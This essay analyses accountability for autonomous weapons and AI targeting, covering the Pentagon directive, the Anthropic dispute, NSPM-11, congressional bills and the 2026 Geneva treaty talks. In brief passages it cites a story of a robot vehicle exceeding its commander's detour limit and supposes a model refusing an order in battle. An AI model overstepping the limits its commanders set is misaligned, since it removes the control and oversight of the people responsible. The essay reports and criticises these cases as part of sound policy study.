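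Suppose that in a campaign soldiers would destroy ten civilian trucks by honest mistake and drones would destroy four. Nobody commits a crime in either case, but six more drivers survive with the drones. Heller is surely right that saving those lives matters more than having someone to prosecute. Machines also don't kill out of anger or revenge, so they could prevent some deliberate crimes.

In a 2025 symposium reply to Heller, Bo agrees that there is already a gap but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" may hide failures of the whole targeting process. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, the commander trusted the analyst's package, and both blame the intelligence. Software adds more people to this chain, such as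 those who label its training data.

Bo also thinks that comparing humans with machines is misleading because armies mostly use them together. If a sergeant approves a wrong label, it makes little sense to count the resulting death as only a human error or only a machine error. She points out that there are no good statistics on human targeting mistakes to compare with a machine's error rate.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, question whether programming a system in advance involves the same human judgement as deciding to kill in the moment. Their concern is close to Heyns's, and a lower death rate would not resolve it.

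Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that whether machines can comply with the law as well as soldiers is an empirical question. He argues that machines may never be good enough for close fighting in cities but may soon outperform people at sea or in the air. A state that wants to use them must show that they comply at least as well as soldiers. He rejects the idea that telling a pickup from a tank takes uniquely human judgement. In human-machine teams, he would keep people in the loop only when the weapons are untrustworthy. His reply doesn't directly address Bo's argument about accountability.

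Heller is convincing about the pickup, but the bakery's truck is a harder case. It is the same model as a military truck, and only its owner and use make it civilian, so recognising the model is not enough to tell them apart. A person watching from the air might not do any better than the software. If the bakery had painted its name on the roof, a machine could in principle learn to look for such signs.

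Bo has the stronger argument on accountability. A count of unpunished deaths doesn't distinguish deaths that nobody could reasonably have prevented from deaths caused by careless work. Machines could cause fewer deaths overall while a larger share resulted from failures such as a warning left in an annex. The strike on the school at Minab may be an example of careless work, whether or not AI was involved. If commanders did bypass warnings about old data, it might still be impossible to prove that they knew the building was a school, but it would be much harder to show that they had done everything feasible to verify the target.

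When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so it is uncertain how judges would treat the sergeant or the major. Bo expects them to rely more on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk. Extending criminal law in this way might close part of the gap, but as Saxon argues, fairness to the accused limits how far it should go. He would instead use state responsibility to complement criminal trials.

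### War torts and imputed accountability

State responsibility also has a gap. If an army took every feasible precaution and still destroyed the flour truck, it may have broken no rule, in which case the driver's family would have no claim to reparation. In her 2022 article *War Torts*, which Bo quotes, the law professor Rebecca Crootof says the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap". A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation without convicting anyone of a crime. Crootof proposes that states pay for civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the act was lawful.

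This would remove most of the difficulties of proof for the driver's family. They would have to show that the state's drone destroyed the truck, but not who had read the annex or whether the major had been careless. This approach also suits accidents with several causes. Crootof observes that errors in data, equipment and communication compound one another, so looking for the single mistake that led to a death can be artificial.

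War torts could also work well with Heller's argument. A state that uses drones would have fewer families to compensate if drones make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and more if they make more mistakes. The cost would give armies a reason to fix a known fault even when no officer risks prison.

However, a rich state might treat compensation as a routine cost of war, and states would have to agree to a system that makes them pay. Secrecy could prevent a family from proving even which army's drone carried out the strike. Money also wouldn't give the family the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve. War torts would therefore have to supplement criminal trials and investigations.

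Reed argues that holding individuals to account for what they did is not enough, because people make important choices throughout a weapon's development and use. Legal reviews and investigations are unreliable, and states have failed to agree on stronger rules. She therefore proposes what she calls imputed accountability, under which people or institutions could be held to account for acts they are liable for but may not have committed themselves. Employers already face something similar when they fail to ensure that a workplace is safe.

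This is a reasonable way to treat an army or a company, which can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it is much more worrying for individuals. If a court could impute a machine's mistake to the sergeant because someone has to answer for it, the law would create a moral crumple zone. Reed doesn't set out a mechanism to prevent this, and she admits that a credible one would be hard to achieve internationally.

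### What autonomy adds

Some gaps in accountability would exist even if the army replaced the drones with a soldier on the hillside who has a rocket launcher. A soldier who honestly mistakes the bakery's truck for a military one and destroys it has not committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. If the mistake was reasonable, the state may not have broken the law, and the family may get nothing. The army still controls the investigation. Banning autonomous weapons would therefore not close these gaps.

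When a soldier attacks a civilian truck after mistaking it for a military one, an investigator can ask why it looked military and check the answer against what was visible from the soldier's position. If the soldier is lying, there may be a crime to prosecute. When a drone chooses the truck, no person has made that mistake, so there is nobody to question about it. The relevant human decisions are more general and further removed from the strike. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers command responsibility, doesn't help because the drone is not a subordinate. If the software's reasoning is opaque, it may also be impossible to prove which decision caused the mistake. These difficulties are greatest when nobody can approve or stop the strike.

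When a person approves every recommendation, the accountability gap that autonomy adds is smaller but easier to overlook. That person can be questioned, but may only be able to say that the screen labelled the truck as military.

Better records would narrow the gap in proof. The Cove suggests that before a strike, the operator should read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model version and the source of its data, and the commander should acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. An AI-recommended strike would trigger a review afterwards, and the record would include how people had verified the target. The article also recommends that lawyers ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Proposed US rules on record-keeping would serve some of the same purposes.

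In the case of the bakery's truck, the most useful record would have been a signed statement that the major had read the annex. It would prove what the major knew, but it might also encourage officers to avoid reading such annexes. Armed forces could prevent this by making it a disciplinary offence to launch a weapon without reading about its known faults. When nobody can watch the strike, the major should also have to record the area, the time limit, the target profile and the expected civilian traffic. A drone likely to lose contact could store its last pictures somewhere that survives the explosion, or a second drone could film the result.

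Developers should have to report known faults directly to the units that use the software, in terms that a planner can apply. For example, a warning that the software mislabels 15 per cent of second-hand army trucks is much more useful than an overall accuracy score. States should repeat the legal review when a developer retrains the model, because the old test results may no longer apply. After a mistake, the army should have to warn every unit that uses the same version and suspend the affected setting until someone fixes it.

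An honest mistake would still not be a war crime under these measures, but it would be easier to distinguish from a careless or deliberate strike, as long as someone outside the unit can see the records. If an army keeps complete logs but shows them to nobody, it can learn from its errors, but the driver's family will still have to take its word for what happened.

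## What United States rules require of the human

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows an officer to launch drones that nobody can recall, as the major did in the bakery example, as long as the drones have passed the required tests and reviews and people have exercised enough judgment over their use. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many officials misunderstand the directive. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it in 2023, and he also co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias. He points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which he and his colleagues left out on purpose.

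### Judgment before launch

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz takes this to mean that an accountable person makes an informed decision before the weapon uses force. That decision can come well before the weapon finds a target.

One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile for use where an enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers this enough human judgment because people make the same two decisions when they fire today's radar-guided missiles, and the new missile differs only in having a smarter seeker.

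A harder case is a later version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside human pilots. A commander might send a group of them to hunt enemy bombers, and they would launch missiles at any they identified. Horowitz would hold the commander responsible for those attacks. He thinks an autonomous tank would be harder still because it could meet so many kinds of target. He expects it would probably need a lot of supervision and a narrower mission.

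This is close to Wood's position that control before launch can be enough, and it has the same weakness. The comparison with existing missiles is convincing for a missile that flies for a minute toward aircraft its crew has already detected, but less so for a jet that patrols for hours, because the commander may know nothing about the particular aircraft it will find.

"Appropriate" also has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings, what it does, how much time there is and how it might fail. A policy that covers both a ship's gun and a tank needs some flexibility, but that flexibility makes violations hard to prove. One commander might study a mission for an hour and another for a minute, and both could call their judgment appropriate.

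### Tests, reviews and exemptions

The directive is more specific about the machine. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, summarised its safeguards as requiring weapons to work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow for termination and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them. Horowitz thinks a missile that nobody can overrule would be acceptable, so termination presumably includes a weapon ending its own attack, for example when it leaves its assigned area.

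Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to do, such as operate within the law. The directive doesn't regulate research, prototypes or experiments, so a company can build and try out a weapon before any senior official must approve it. The deputy defence secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch has criticised the directive as an inadequate substitute for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

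Weapons that defend bases and ships, such as Phalanx, are exempt from the senior reviews, as are non-lethal weapons. Horowitz says existing procedures already make such weapons safe enough, and that the Navy has used Phalanx safely for decades, including recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to doubt that defensive weapons need less scrutiny, since developers had not fully fixed a fault that tests had already revealed. Senior reviewers might also have accepted the fault. The main reason for the exemption seems to be that defensive weapons have little time to react, but this also makes it hard for their crews to catch a mistake.

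### From "human operator" to "operator"

The 2012 directive's definition of an autonomous weapon mentioned "a human operator", but the 2023 version has only "an operator". On its own, the new wording might let a computer program count as the operator. On that reading, if command software chose a truck and a drone attacked it, the drone would be semi-autonomous because an "operator" had selected its target. It could then avoid the senior reviews.

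This reading is hard to defend because the rest of the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise human judgment, which a program cannot do. The missing word therefore seems to be a drafting weakness rather than a change of policy, and the Pentagon could easily restore it.

The Pentagon presented the revision as modest. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) states that the core of the policy was unchanged and that the update reflected advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. Pentagon rules also require officials to review each directive every ten years. The new version added the department's ethical principles for AI. It also created a working group to gather information for the senior reviewers, but Horowitz told reporters that the approval requirements stayed the same, according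 to Breaking Defense (2023).

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that supply AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted contract changes that would remove these safeguards, and Anthropic refused. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang describes as unprecedented coercive action against the company.

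"Any lawful use" could include a weapon with no human in the loop, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons and international law has no general ban on them. Yet in June a Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that is right, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have had little effect on the Pentagon's current operations. The Pentagon could still object to a supplier ruling out a lawful use it might want later.

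The dispute is partly about which people should control a weapon in advance. When a company forbids a use by contract, or trains a model to refuse it, people at the company have made a decision about force before any officer is involved. McFarland's argument that developers help determine what a weapon does would also apply to that decision. The Pentagon wants officers to make the decision. The same official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command.

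There is a good argument for the Pentagon's position. Officers, unlike companies, answer to an elected government and to military courts for how they use force, and a model that refused an order during a battle could get soldiers killed. Developers, though, may know about faults that their customers don't, as in the bakery example. Banning some uses is a crude way to deal with such a fault, but it works even if no officer reads the test results.

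### The June memorandum

President Trump sided with the Pentagon on 5 June by signing the memorandum NSPM-11. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

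Preventing secret modifications is a sensible safety measure, but barring a supplier from limiting use removes one possible check at the design stage and leaves more to the judgment of the officers who use the system.

The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The update must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, including its requirement that people be able to monitor AI systems and correct them "as needed". The new directive could settle whether people must be able to correct a system during the last minute of an attack, or whether fixing its software before the next launch is enough. Horowitz's missile would meet only the second standard, because nobody can correct it after launch.

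The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. As the deadline approached, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argued that better definitions would not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the weapons.

Gallego had worried that a rushed revision would shorten testing or make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing people in an allied country so that the country would close its bases to American forces.

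Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date in six months. Horowitz said he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could make a difference by writing the human's central role in decisions about force into law. A law would also be harder to change than a directive that the Pentagon reviews every year.

### What Congress proposed

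Congress was already working on this as part of the annual defence act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June, and the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own on 10 June. The full House passed a bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. It was still a draft when Myers (2026) reported on it the next day in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*.

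The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and on standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The June proposals on human judgment differ considerably on what the human should do. They are not law, and the final act may not match them.

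The Senate committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. According to Liang, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets and give their controllers enough data to monitor them. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase associated with the Democratic senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that his provision was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

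If the Pentagon had to apply these requirements strictly, they would go beyond clarifying the directive and put a person at least on the loop for every weapon. That would exclude Horowitz's missile and any weapon that hunts for targets alone after losing its link, which would be a serious disadvantage in a war with heavy jamming. A strict reading also seems at odds with the committee's wish to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The requirements could be read more loosely, since a timer that shuts down a drone after an hour is also a way to end an attack, but a timer doesn't let anyone supervise the drone.

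Even the strict reading would not guarantee much control. A Patriot crew can supervise its battery and abort an interceptor, yet a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18. The committee's other measures might help more. It would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that units could learn from each other's problems with the same weapon. It would also have the Pentagon study whether using AI causes troops to lose essential skills, one of Bainbridge's main concerns. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

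The House committee would tell the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department. This would make the policy easier to adapt, but it would also let the people who want to use the weapons decide how much human judgment is appropriate.

**The HALO Act**, which Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, is the most demanding of the three. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require a "designated commander" to answer for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed, and to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". Each weapon would have limits on its targets, area and time, which it could not loosen without explicit human authorisation. If it could not complete an attack within those limits, it would have to stop until people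 had reassessed the situation.

In Hepworth and colleagues' story of the robot vehicle, the machine exceeded its commander's limit on detours when its message failed to get through. The HALO Act would forbid an armed machine to do the same, which is a clear improvement on relying on software to predict what the commander would have wanted.

The bill's choice of commander is less helpful, because it defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For several thousand drones, that could be a general who doesn't know the area where one of them attacks a truck. The general may answer for a whole "class of engagements", so a single decision could cover every engagement in that class. The bill would make it easy to name someone responsible, but that person might have less control over the attack than the major who planned it.

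Under another provision, an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected. The rule mentions general classes and types of target as well as individual targets and specific groups, so it is unclear whether an operator could select "enemy bombers" as a class and let the aircraft find them after the link fails. If so, Horowitz's uncrewed jets could continue their mission. If the operator must have selected each bomber or a particular flight of them, the jets would have to stop looking for new ones.

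The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon is also wider than the Pentagon's. It covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on its own, whereas the Pentagon's directive covers only weapons that both select *and* engage them. An AI-guided missile that flies itself to a tank its crew has chosen would seem to qualify, because it engages the tank on its own. It could then need senior review, since the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they can't also work as autonomous ones. Changing "or" to "and" would avoid sending many familiar weapons to senior reviewers.

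The bill handles defensive weapons better by keeping most of their exemption but requiring a senior review if they will operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilian ones in crowded surroundings. A modified weapon would also need a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings had changed materially.

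The texts place human judgment at different points:

| Text | Before use, in design and testing | At launch | While the weapon operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Tests for all, and senior reviews for some weapons | The main point at which people decide | No general requirement that a person can intervene |
| NSPM-11 | AI must be reliable and controllable | Left to the chain of command | People must be able to monitor and correct the system "as needed" |
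| Senate committee's text | Puts the directive's reviews into law and adds test criteria | Appropriate human judgment | Supervision and a way to intervene or end an attack |
| House committee's text | Left largely to the Pentagon | Left largely to the Pentagon | Left largely to the Pentagon |
| HALO Act | Reviews, and displays that operators can understand | A commander sets targets, area and time | New authorisation for any change, and limits after a lost link |

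The HALO Act and the Senate committee's text would both require records of how a weapon selected its targets. The HALO Act would also require records of the operator's actions, which could help an investigator find out whether the operator studied a recommendation or just clicked through it. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in Congress's efforts to protect civilians.

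The HALO Act would let testers check whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, but the bill doesn't require them to. The Patriot shootdowns and the experiments on automation bias suggest that these checks should be compulsory. Otherwise, a weapon could pass every required test of its hardware and software without anyone finding out whether its operator can catch a mistake.

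### The nuclear exception

Nuclear weapons are the one area where American policy explicitly calls for a human in the loop. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" whenever an action is critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, or to carrying that decision out. Horowitz finds the phrase "human in the loop" awkward even here, but thinks it makes sense because of the weapons' unique destructive power.

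The commitment applies throughout the operation, including when people assess a warning of attack before the president decides and when they carry out the order. If a computer reported incoming missiles, for example, a person would have to take part in judging whether the report was true.

The Senate committee's text would put a ban into law, but apparently a narrower one. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons technology and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Software that assesses warnings or picks targets does not itself make that decision. The Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but Liang reports that the committee did not include it.

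The HALO Act follows the 2022 wording more closely. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions, "including" those on nuclear weapons. The word "including" might extend the ban to other presidential decisions, such as ordering a conventional air raid.

The wider wording is better because a false warning could lead a president to make a terrible decision even if no machine makes the decision. But the wording still requires only that a person be involved. Someone assessing a nuclear warning would need evidence from a separate sensor, and enough time to look at it, to avoid trusting a false report as people did in Central Command's account of the F/A-18's loss.

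## How treaty talks define the human's part

While Congress debated the Pentagon's directive, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on which weapons an international treaty should cover. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the landmine rules of 1980 and 1996. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

A treaty's rules apply only to weapons that fit its definition, so a government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough could support a complete ban on them and give up nothing.

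### Three weapons under five definitions

In a 2018 paper for the talks, China proposed a very narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon would have to be lethal, work without human intervention throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once started. It would also have to attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations. In 2022 China applied similar criteria only to weapons it called "unacceptable", which left room for milder rules on others.

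British military doctrine from 2017 reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". To count as autonomous, a drone sent to protect a convoy would have to grasp the purpose of the order and work out its own plan. Britain has since changed its vocabulary, and The Cove quotes a 2024 British policy that requires "appropriate human oversight".

Other proposed definitions were just as narrow. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, recorded an April 2018 suggestion to define autonomous weapons as having "neither human control after activation nor subordination to the chain of command". No army is likely to want a weapon outside its chain of command, so a ban based on that definition would require armies to give up very little.

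The Red Cross counts as autonomous any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The definition in the Pentagon's directive covers much the same weapons. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a computer program cannot be one.

The definitions give very different results for a Phalanx gun, a radar-hunting Harpy and a drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked:

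| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Not covered, because the operator can stop it | Not covered, because it doesn't learn and attacks only certain radars | Not covered, because a person picks the target |
| Britain, 2017 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Red Cross | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Pentagon | Covered, as a supervised weapon | Covered | Not covered, because it is semi-autonomous |
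| Geneva expert group, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Not covered if it can only follow the marked vehicle |

The Harpy comes closest to meeting China's definition, because its crew cannot stop it once it is out of contact. But people program its search area and its library of radar signals. No existing weapon clearly meets the British definition.

A treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly without banning them all. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, urged states to adopt a broad definition and then write both prohibitions and positive obligations for the weapons it covers. Switzerland and others want a two-tier treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. Such a treaty could cover Phalanx and still let navies use it.

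Even the broad definitions leave out software that proposes targets for a person to approve. A treaty based on them would not cover Maven, or Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

### What the expert group agreed to cover

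The Geneva expert group (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets its target parameters, as the Harpy's crew does. A weapon used only to destroy objects also counts, so shooting down missiles does not exempt Phalanx.

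In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, in den Bosch stated his understanding of the definition for the record. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that neither a system's main function nor its designers' purpose matters.

The United States had taken a different approach in its statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), which described a missile that can recognise tanks. American practice classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank, and as autonomous if the operator sends it to circle over an area and find tanks.

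Under the chair's reading, that missile would seem to count in both cases because it *can* find its own tank. The same would be true of a drone with terminal guidance whose software also had a search mode, even if its operator always marked the target. This could bring many ordinary-looking weapons under the treaty, but a test based on capability is easier for investigators to apply to a recovered drone.

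The definition also excludes targets that people have already chosen, including a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch said this means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets such as "tanks".

Several states thought the exclusion was too wide. According to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, Ireland called it a "loophole" because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther the weapon flies. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had determined each one.

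In Just Security's drone swarm example, the brigade chose a tank formation as its target, but the tanks had scattered by the time the drones arrived. Under the chair's explanation, the formation was a specific group when the brigade chose it. The explanation doesn't settle whether the exclusion still applies while the drones search a village for individual tanks that may have belonged to that formation. Bangladesh's wording would help only if it required the brigade to identify each tank. A time limit on the exclusion would address Ireland's concern more directly.

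### Judgement, control and the order of the words

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of these weapons. It said that states should provide this through several measures:

- **Command.** A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- **Scale.** Users limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
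- **Changes.** The weapon cannot significantly alter its mission parameters without a human, including through learning while in use.
- **Stopping.** People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or deactivate itself.
- **Place and target.** The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures are close to the precautions Wood recommends for weapons that nobody can recall. Because of the draft's "and/or", a drone with a timer could comply even if its operator couldn't reach it. The draft therefore didn't require a human on the loop, whereas the US Senate committee's text, read strictly, would.

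By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". In a session covered by another UN transcript, Israel's delegate said the change mattered because the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. McFarland makes much the same argument. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one.

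Another proposed edit would have required people to be able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. In the same session, Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which is impossible in air defence when a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is sound for a single burst from Phalanx. But a ship's officer can still turn the gun off between attacks, and a looser version of the clause could have required only that. The looser version would have usefully distinguished Phalanx from the Harpy, whose crew could not meet even that requirement after losing contact with the weapon.

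The Red Cross took a middle position. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Türkiye wanted it recorded that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" or as setting a new legal standard.

Late changes also removed several safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final report no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

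The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had gone further in August, proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. An earlier draft had contained that restriction, but the July draft did not.

That rule would not have saved the bakery's truck if the major had been targeting army trucks, because the software mistook it for one. But it would have stopped the major from expanding the target profile to include civilian trucks that the enemy was borrowing. The limits on area and time would have helped more if they had kept the drones away from the road during the bakery's deliveries.

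### What the text would settle about blame

The December draft says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". If states adopted it as binding law, the major who launched the drones could not escape blame by saying the software chose the truck. The state would also have to ensure individual accountability through a chain of human command and have an effective internal system for investigating possible violations.

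The draft would not make an honest mistake a war crime, though, or change what a prosecutor must prove under the Rome Statute. The army would also still investigate itself. The draft's provisions on testing and training might help the driver's family more. They say states should ensure that the chain of command understands a weapon's capabilities and limitations. An army that left the 15 per cent error rate in an annex would have fallen short of this, but "should" makes the provision weaker than a duty.

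The September cuts made the text less useful for assigning blame. They removed references to design and development, so the text has less about the engineers, who knew most about the fault. Armies also have less reason to keep records that would show who knew what, because the cuts removed traceability.

It is also unclear who has to make the legal judgement. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, discusses this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The draft's phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must make the whole assessment, or only that a person must answer for it. Sari argues roughly as follows:

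1. The law requires an attacker to verify the specific object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the object ahead is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.
2. If a weapon finds its own target, nobody can complete this check before activating it, because there is no specific object yet.
3. The weapon therefore has to do part of the check.
4. A rule that reserved the whole assessment for people would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which neither the Red Cross nor the states drafting the text intend.

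He concludes that the phrase should mean that a person answers for the assessment. The Red Cross instead wants people to make the assessment themselves before activation.

Sari is convincing about weapons that roam over roads and towns, but less so about a narrow use such as the Phalanx gun firing over an empty sea. The ship's officer may know enough about the surroundings to rule out everything except missiles. If so, the gun has little left to verify. The Red Cross's limits are meant to create that situation.

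On Sari's reading, an army may delegate a check only if its operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account for the result afterwards. He based this condition on the draft's requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group deleted these requirements, among others, ten days after his essay appeared. An army could then delegate the check under a text that no longer stated the conditions that made delegation acceptable.

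### The Review Conference

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. The Cove describes their statement as a call for meaningful human control and notes that Australia did not join. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Jurist reports that during the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

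A dispute over observers' rights delayed the conference's work when it opened on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support.

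Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed wording was cut back. On Friday the delegates discussed a "framework protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, the text contained a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended shortly before five.

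The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide later whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions. Russia held that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, says Washington largely wanted states to impose their own controls in line with the law of armed conflict.

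Existing law applies to these weapons, as the Red Cross agrees, but Sari and the Red Cross disagree about whether that law allows a machine to carry out part of the duty to verify a target. If each state decides this for itself, one army could consider a launch lawful while its ally considers it a violation. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

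The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome "an empty agreement". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

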